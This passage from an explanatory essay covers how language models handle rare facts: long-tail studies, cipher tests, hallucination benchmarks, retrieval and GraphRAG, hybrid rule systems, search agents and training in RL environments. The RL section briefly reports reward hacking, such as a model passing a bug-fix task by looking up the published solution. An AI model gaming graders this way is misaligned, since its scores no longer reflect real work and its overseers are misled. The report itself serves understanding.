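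Collecting more text would not have helped much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections built by different teams in different ways, and found that a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. The correlations between the collections' fact counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. This fits the mathematics of the long tail, in which each further gain in coverage takes far more data than the last.

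On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose slowly with model size, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM has. The estimate varied with the models and questions, and the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵. Human accuracy was also a demanding target, because the people could read the relevant text while BLOOM had to answer from memory.

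### Eggnog and wormsnakes

Researchers often describe CLIP's results as "zero-shot", meaning that it recognises kinds of object without further training on labelled examples of them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how many examples of each CLIP's training data already contained. They counted a picture as an example only if its caption mentioned the concept and image-tagging software detected it in the picture.

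They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 similar to CLIP and 24 that generate pictures from text. Each tenfold increase in examples went with about the same gain in performance. Google's researchers had found this pattern in 2017 for whole collections of pictures, and the new study found it when comparing individual concepts within a collection. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare.

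To check this pattern, the group took a training set of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. A network trained on the rest still did better on more common concepts, and so did models trained entirely on artificially generated pictures and captions.

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 pictures of the 290 concepts that were rarest across the training collections, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and a bird called the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP-style models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Part of this drop may be because some of the concepts are hard to tell apart from similar ones, as the tropical kingbird is from other kingbirds.

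The larger models were catching up, though. Among them, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!". If that continued, better models would eventually close most of the gap. The study therefore shows that models learned rare concepts inefficiently, but not that they faced a fixed limit.

### A cipher that worked at some shifts and not others

Models have to get facts from somewhere, so it isn't surprising that they miss rare ones. It is more surprising when a model can follow a procedure in one case but not in another that is equally simple. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected that training a model to predict the next word, which is what "autoregression" means here, would affect how it performs quite different tasks.

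Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift from 1 to 25, and gave it the size of the shift and a worked example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. The three shifts that worked are the most common ones on the web. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining how the cipher works.

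The wrong answers were often fluent. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." A user who couldn't check the cipher would have had no reason to doubt GPT-4's answer.

McCoy and colleagues explained the errors with the same product that statistical translation systems used:

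P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well a possible answer matches the coded message. For a shift cipher, only one answer matches, so the second factor, how likely the answer is as ordinary text, should make no difference. But a model that has seen few examples of a particular cipher estimates the first factor badly, so it tends to produce sentences that sound likely.

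If this explanation is right, unlikely answers should be harder to decode even with a familiar cipher. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often, so it had no general problem with sorting backwards.

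In most of these tests, GPT-4 had to answer immediately instead of working through the steps first. McCoy and colleagues accepted that better prompting might raise all the scores. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for such models than common ones, not that the models can't do them.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to work through problems in steps before answering. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks.

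The new model did far better than GPT-4 on the rare tasks. GPT-4 had correctly formed words from the first letters of the items in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. The new model scored 100% and 99.9%. These scores might have meant that frequency no longer mattered, or that the tasks had become too easy to show its effect.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding ciphers that shifted letters by 13 places than by 12, unless the answer was a very likely sentence. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It generated much more reasoning text for the rarer versions of some tasks, even when it got them right.

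In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) prompted models to decode ciphers step by step. Probability and memorisation affected the models' accuracy, but the models also showed signs of real reasoning. Leading models can now also write and run short programs, which shift letters by 12 places as easily as by 13.

No one appears to have published repeats of these experiments on the leading models of 2026. Counting how often a fact occurs requires the training data, which the largest developers keep private. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge. Because that evidence is older, the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

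### Learning a procedure instead of an answer

A model that needed to see every possible sum would never be good at arithmetic, because nobody could write them all out. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated what models learn from instead. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

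The direct way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Retraining once for each of millions of documents would take an infeasible amount of computing, so the group used a mathematical approximation. Even with this approximation, ranking all the training data for one question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining. They used a sample of 5 million documents and looked for the answers in the 500 most influential ones.

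| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the group found steps of the solution in documents that were in the sample but outside the top 500. The influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, they included explanations of the formula and computer code that applied it. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others.

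This weakens the case that models need to see every example. A model that learns how to calculate a slope can treat all pairs of points as one kind of case, which leaves far fewer rare cases to cover. But the influence mostly did not carry over from one type of calculation to another, so the training data still has to include the procedure itself. GPT-4's cipher results also show that a model may learn a procedure for a few common cases without learning its general form.

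Ruis and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might have missed rare but highly influential documents, though they thought this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about how models fail on harder problems.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned better from language, code and mathematics when they were first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. This data contains no facts about the world, so the improvement can't come from covering more facts.

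### Knowing when not to answer

McCarthy's second complaint about expert systems was that they usually did not recognise their own limitations. A model with gaps in its knowledge is much safer if its answers disclose them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built to measure whether they do.

The original test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models can't search for the answers and are told to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coke, the fuel in Cyc's first encyclopedia article. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

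The benchmark's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A model with a rate of 59% that answered two-thirds of all questions correctly would therefore be wrong on about 20% of the total, not 59%. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, while declining to answer loses nothing.

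In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

A year later, results were much better on a revised version. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, even though the revision had removed questions that had become too easy. The questions aren't sorted by how often their answers appear in training data, but the progress suggests that Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation underestimated what models could learn without growing millions of times larger.

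Hallucination rates still varied widely. The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from the benchmark's page.

| Model, autumn 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Differences in coverage don't explain this spread well. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in correct answers, yet it guessed far more often than Carbon when it didn't have the answer. Fable 5.1 also answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but Carbon was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer. Fable 5.1's published scores, 68% correct and a main score of 46, imply that about 22% of its answers were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%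 imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong.

Training that rewards guessing is a more likely cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its own models on another factual test. One got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The other got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. A ranking based only on correct answers would put the first model ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

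A low rate can also come from too much caution, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon's high main score shows that it didn't lose many correct answers by being cautious. Argon's 4% is harder to interpret without knowing how many questions it declined but could have answered.

Models may also detect some gaps in their knowledge more easily than others. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection-research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The best models gave substantially made-up answers for at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest for about 65%. An invented name is entirely unfamiliar, whereas many AA-Omniscience questions cover subjects a model has partly learned, so a wrong answer can seem plausible.

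Neither test covers failures like MYCIN's advice on cholera, where the program had an answer but lacked the concepts needed to detect the error. Where the problem is a missing fact, though, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates may work well with search tools, because a model has to detect that it lacks a fact before it can decide to look it up.

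## Looking facts up: retrieval and knowledge graphs

Retrieval augmentation lets a language model look up facts by giving it relevant documents along with the question. This brings back the explicit store of knowledge that pretraining had seemed to make unnecessary. As with Cyc, people can read the store and correct a mistake or add a fact without retraining the model. But the store usually holds ordinary text, so nobody has to translate it into logic.

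### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual abbreviation, RAG. Their system works as follows:

1. Software splits Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, *d*, in advance.
3. When a question arrives, another network turns it into a vector, *q*, of the same length.
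4. The system scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, written *d*·*q*. It fetches the few passages with the highest scores.
5. A language model reads the question with each fetched passage in turn, and gives a probability for each possible answer.
6. The system adds these probabilities together, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better.

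The last step uses this formula, where the sum covers the fetched passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The weight of a passage, P(passage | question), is proportional to *e* raised to the power *d*·*q*. Suppose the question is where Dante was born, and the system fetches a passage about his childhood in Florence, with a score of 2.0, and one about his tomb in Ravenna, with a score of 1.6. Their weights are then about 0.6 and 0.4. With invented probabilities for the answers, the calculation looks like this:

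| Passage | Weight | Probability of "Florence" | Probability of "Ravenna" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Tomb | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Combined | | 0.62 | 0.29 |

If the search had given the tomb passage a weight of 0.8, "Ravenna" would have won by 0.56 to 0.34, even though the language model processed both passages as before.

Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that repeats the weighting for every word, so one answer can draw on several passages. Most later systems skip the weighting and give the model all the fetched text at once.

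Lewis and colleagues' system got 44.5% of a standard set of factual questions exactly right, using a language model with only 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters that answered without fetching any passages got at most 36.6%. When none of the fetched passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% right, because it could also use what it had learned in pretraining. They could update its knowledge by replacing the store of passages.

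### Rare and popular subjects

Kandpal and colleagues had found that a large model answered questions about a fact reliably only when thousands of training documents mentioned it. With retrieval, a single document can be enough, so rare facts should benefit most. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and estimated how well known each subject was from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

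On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right from memory, and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions when given one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

Across all the questions, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points. That figure combines a larger gain with a substantial loss:

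| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the fetched paragraph contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

The harm was mostly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 answered correctly on its own but got wrong when given an unhelpful paragraph. It got nearly half of all questions wrong both with and without a retrieved paragraph, usually because the search had not found one containing the answer. Mallen and colleagues fetched only one paragraph per question, so a system that fetches several should miss the answer less often.

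They reduced the harm by retrieving only when a subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike, and it could halve the cost of using GPT-3. The rule works because models tend to know less about subjects with fewer page views. It does not rely on GPT-3 to detect gaps in its own knowledge, but a developer would need another measure for subjects without a Wikipedia page.

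### When the search misses what is in the store

Most systems represent each document by a single vector, and there is a mathematical limit to how well this can work. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of *n* documents in which any set of *k* documents might be the right result for some question. Each set needs its own question vector. These vectors must be a certain distance apart, or the search could not rank the right documents clearly above the wrong ones. Only so many vectors can fit that far apart in a space with *d* dimensions, which gives:

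*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*, and γ is half the required gap in score between right and wrong documents. For a million documents and a γ of 0.1, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

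In practice, vectors need more dimensions than this minimum. For pairs from 100 documents, the formula requires 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers.

Few people will ever want 1,000 documents in an arbitrary combination, so the theorem alone isn't a big concern for ordinary use. Weller and colleagues therefore built a simple test from short descriptions of what 50,000 invented people like. It asks 1,000 questions, such as who likes apples, and each has two people as its correct answer. Leading vector models put fewer than 20% of the right people in their top 100 results. They couldn't fully solve a version with only 46 people, even when they could return 20 of them for each question.

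The theorem does not explain that last result, because Weller and colleagues showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 people, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Further training on similar questions hardly helped. A more likely explanation is that these models are poor at fitting a long list of unrelated facts into one vector, a practical weakness that better designs might fix.

Keyword search, a much older method, scored almost perfectly. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by about 89%, compared with 39% for one of the vector models. The two methods fail on different questions, so there is good reason to combine them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly after reading all 46 descriptions. Having a model read everything avoids the need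 to search, but is impractical for millions of documents.

### Answering when the text is not enough

A search can also return text that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the text sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Sufficient text can still be wrong, since the definition concerns only whether it settles the question.

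Fetched documents made models more accurate but also less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to let models answer more questions. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information, and sometimes when they did.

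A language model can judge with about 93% accuracy whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. Refusing whenever it is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because leading models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right, from memory, from partial clues or by luck. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the judgement about the text with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%, depending on the model and questions. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less reliably. All these models date from 2024, and the large differences between models on AA-Omniscience in 2026 suggest that the problem now depends heavily on which model a developer chooses.

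Legal research is harder still, because a passage that clearly answers a question may no longer be the law. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its retrieval-based tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this tool and two other commercial ones on more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

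The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, answering 65% of the questions correctly. Westlaw's answered 42% correctly and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the others. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either refusing to answer or failing to support what it wrote. The products have probably changed a lot since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now.

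The reasons for the errors have probably lasted longer. In one trial, LexisNexis's tool applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Many real court opinions use the old test, and their wording closely matches the question. A lawyer knows to check whether a later court has overruled an opinion, whether it applies in the right state, and whether the case involves an exception. Magesh and colleagues point out that searching for similar text reveals none of this.

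### GraphRAG

Ordinary retrieval is also a poor way to answer a question about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, because no single passage contains the answer. Microsoft researchers developed GraphRAG for such questions. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe these steps:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks of about 600 tokens.
2. A language model lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them. From a news item about a chipmaker called NeoChip, it extracts NeoChip, its former owner Quantum Systems, and the fact that Quantum Systems owned it from 2016 until it went public.
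3. The software merges entries with the same name into a knowledge graph, in which relationships that come up repeatedly count for more.
4. A clustering program divides the graph into groups of closely connected entities, and divides those into smaller groups.
5. The language model writes a summary of every group, starting with the smallest.
6. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates its usefulness from 0 to 100. It then combines the most useful drafts.

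NELL needed years and many separate extractors to build its graph. GraphRAG builds one for a private document collection in a few hours because it uses a language model that already reads English well.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 broad questions for each. Another language model compared the answers and rated GraphRAG's more comprehensive than ordinary retrieval's at least 72% of the time, but it rated ordinary retrieval's answers more direct.

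The researchers also had the model summarise the original text in batches without the graph, a useful check after the experiments with a scrambled ConceptNet. The judge slightly preferred most versions of GraphRAG to this method, but the number of factual claims in the answers did not differ significantly. The graph's clearest advantage was that the model read over 97% less text per question when it answered from the top-level summaries, though building the graph for the podcasts took nearly five hours. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often the methods produced made-up claims.

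Using a language model as the judge is also a weakness. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) found that such a judge often changed its preference when the two answers swapped places, so the study also used questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage correct on one set of questions that require combining information from several news articles. GraphRAG's "local" search looks up entities related to the question and summaries of small groups of entities, while "global" search uses only high-level summaries.

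| Type of question | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| Comparison | 57.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Order of events | 30.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Not answerable from the documents | 96.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 |
| All questions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 64.4 |

The graph helped most with the order of events, probably because it brings together facts from different articles. Ordinary retrieval was slightly better on a separate set of questions about single facts. The largest difference was on questions whose answers were not in the documents, where the right response was to say there was not enough information. With global search, the model got only 19% of these right. High-level summaries touch on almost every subject in a collection, which may have made the model more likely to answer.

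Improving the graph made this problem worse. When Han and colleagues built it with a stronger language model, overall accuracy with local search rose from 71% to 75%, but accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 89% to 81%. The models that wrote the answers date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining to answer such questions.

GraphRAG took 5,560 seconds to prepare this collection, about 40 times as long as ordinary retrieval, although its searches were somewhat faster. A different design, which looks up relationships in the graph step by step, took more than eight times as long to search as ordinary retrieval and was much less accurate. For two other sets of questions, only about two-thirds of the answers appeared in the graph, because extraction had missed the rest. Giving the model the results of both ordinary retrieval and GraphRAG worked better than either alone, but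 requires running both.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *When to use Graphs in RAG* that common tests don't require the kind of reasoning graphs are meant to support. A typical question is who founded a company and where that person was born, which takes two simple lookups. Explaining why the company failed in a particular country would require connecting its late entry, supply problems and fines. The criticism is fair, and scores on lookup questions are a poor guide for developers whose users mostly ask for explanations.

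### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

Ordinary retrieval and GraphRAG both leave the reasoning to the language model. In 2023, Lenat and Gary Marcus proposed connecting language models to a system that reasons explicitly. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explaining its reasoning, revising conclusions when new facts arrive, and having an accurate picture of what it doesn't know. They suggested five ways to combine a language model with Cyc:

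- Cyc could check the model's statements and reject false ones.
- Cyc could generate millions of everyday truths for the model to train on.
- The model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, so that Cyc's knowledge base would grow faster.
- Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation, which the model would put into English.
- Cyc could supply the reasons and sources behind an answer.

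Generating training statements with Cyc would directly address reporting bias. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds nothing useful, because everyone takes this for granted. Cyc could deduce it from more general rules and output it as a training statement.

Lenat and Marcus did not test any of these combinations, but they reported one attempt to translate English into CycL. GPT-3 turned a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into what looked like good CycL, but its version said that the date touched the object. They thought Cyc might be able to repair drafts like this, which could be easier than translating the English from scratch.

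Cyc's reasoning also has gaps. By 2023 it had more than 1,100 specialised modules. A general theorem prover was supposed to handle everything they could not, but Cycorp quietly turned it off around 2013, after more than a million queries in a row timed out. Lenat and Marcus report that the only effect was to make Cyc a little faster, but Cyc now has no fallback for problems that none of its modules can handle.

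No one seems to have publicly tested a language model connected to Cyc itself since then. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc has had little influence on other AI research partly because it is a closed system.

Other researchers have built the same arrangement with smaller rule systems. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, and a language model drafts a formal version, which the user sees before it takes effect. A separate reasoning engine then derives the conclusions, and the language model only explains them.

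This guards against errors in reasoning but not in translation. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a similar prototype for public services and acknowledges that its rule engine can't reject a value that has the right form but is wrong. If an applicant mentions two children and the language model records three, the engine will apply every rule correctly and reach the wrong decision. The prototype therefore asks users to confirm each value the model inferred.

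Adding rules does not always help, either. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to connect language models with rules, and report that in some measurements the language model alone did as well or better. A rule engine is most useful where the rules are already explicit and somebody may have to defend the decision, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Cyc was meant to handle everyday common sense, where neither condition holds.

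### Agents that search repeatedly

A system that searches once has to find everything it needs from the wording of the question. A search agent is a language model that reads the results, identifies what is still missing and searches again. Repeated searching suits problems in which each search depends on the last, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. In the tests in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), agents could take up to 25 steps, alternating between reasoning and searching.

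BrowseComp is a widely used test of this skill. Its questions have short answers, but finding them takes persistent browsing because each question combines several conditions and the evidence is scattered across obscure pages. In August 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) listed a score of 91.2% for Kimi K3, the highest among the models it surveyed. Inkling scored 77.1% and Sarvam-105B 49.5%. Newer models may have scored higher. HyperBrowseComp is a harder test that adds images and more languages.

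These scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the search engine. BrowseComp-Plus separates the search engine's effect from the model's by replacing the live web with a fixed set of documents. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), it has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, and people have marked which documents contain the evidence. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a small model with 7 billion parameters got 4.4% of the answers exactly right, and 7.7% after training in how to search. The documents contained the evidence for every question, so when the model answered wrongly, it must have failed to find the evidence or to use it.

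The difference between this small model and Kimi K3 is too large for the tests alone to explain, although BrowseComp-Plus required an exact match here. Models with similar information available can differ greatly in how well they search, and adding documents does not teach them that skill.

### Failures that a store can't fix

A document store is a very good way to supply missing facts, and it widens coverage with little effort. One good article on Legionnaires' disease would replace the new rules that MYCIN needed, and the store could hold a million rare facts without a model having to memorise any of them.

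In the cholera case, whether retrieval helps depends on the search. A search for how to treat cholera would return advice about replacing fluids, and a modern system would probably pass it on. But MYCIN's task was to choose drugs for an infection. A search for the best antibiotic against the cholera bacterium could return an accurate article on tetracycline that did not mention fluids, and the system would repeat MYCIN's mistake while citing an accurate source. To avoid this, the system would have to work from the goal of treatment and check what might kill the patient, rather than only look up a drug.

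Sometimes there is nothing to look up. The question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 no reason to search, and articles on walking, driving or car washes would hardly have helped.

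## Training on many environments by reinforcement learning

A model can get facts from a document store, but it needs skill to search the store well. Developers now try to teach models such skills by having them practise in simulated settings, such as an online shop or a broken piece of software. If a model fails at a job because it has never done a similar one, they give it more kinds of job to practise.

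### Environments, tasks and graders

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people from AI companies and from startups that build reinforcement-learning (RL) environments. They describe an RL environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and everything that determines what those actions do, such as the files on a computer or the state of a website. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the result and is usually a program or another language model.

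One example of an environment is a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings. The task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often have only one task each, because it is fairly cheap to set up a real project as it stood before someone fixed a bug. The model tries to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

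### One update with eight attempts

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a task with one another. With eight attempts, one update works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
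3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is that attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. It also limits how far one update can go.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula for step 3:

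advantage of attempt *i* = reward of attempt *i* − average reward of the group

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125. The success has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125.

| Successes out of eight | Average reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
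| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

When every attempt at a task fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so the attempts use computing time but the model learns nothing from them.

Very hard tasks are therefore wasteful even when they are possible. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 85% of groups. With 64 attempts per group, that falls to 27%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves, since it may become able to solve them as it improves.

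The method can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so it relies on pretraining to make the first success possible. The signal is also crude. An attempt may take hundreds of steps, and all of them get the same advantage, including any mistakes made on the way to a correct answer.

### What practice costs

Most interviewees who gave a price said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. By comparison, Project Halo paid about $10,000 to encode each page of a chemistry textbook.

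Total spending on environments is much larger than it was for hand-written knowledge. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, five times Liu's estimate of what Cyc cost over four decades. That is still small compared with spending on computing, which Barber and Denain put at around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money in computing than it cost to buy.

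Reward hacking was still the interviewees' main worry about quality, although models had become better behaved over the previous year. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the published solution or find a later version of the project with the bug already fixed. One founder said it took many rounds of checking to make a grader robust.

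Reward hacking comes from brittleness in the grader. A grader works on the right and wrong answers its author anticipated but can fail on others, much as the car loan program approved an applicant who had started work before birth. Training makes this worse because the model makes thousands of attempts and the update strengthens whatever scores well.

Builders also struggle to maintain quality as they produce more. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Others said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that it was hard to check that they weren't having a language model write the tasks.

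### How many levels a game player needs

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In an early measurement of how much practice is enough, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels of the same game.

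Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on those levels, apparently because what they learned on one level helped with others.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the levels in a fixed order, and an agent had to finish one to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the levels came in random order, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

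These agents had no pretraining, so the figure of 10,000 is weak evidence of how many tasks a language model needs. Larger networks also generalised better from the same number of levels. Scores on practised levels can rise a long way without any improvement on new ones, so they are an unreliable measure of progress. Every test level had the same rules and controls as the training levels, so even an agent that did equally well on both had learned to play only one game.

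### Environments that a model writes

Hand-built environments are expensive, so developers have started to generate them. DeepSeek used a language model to produce 1,827 environments in the following way:

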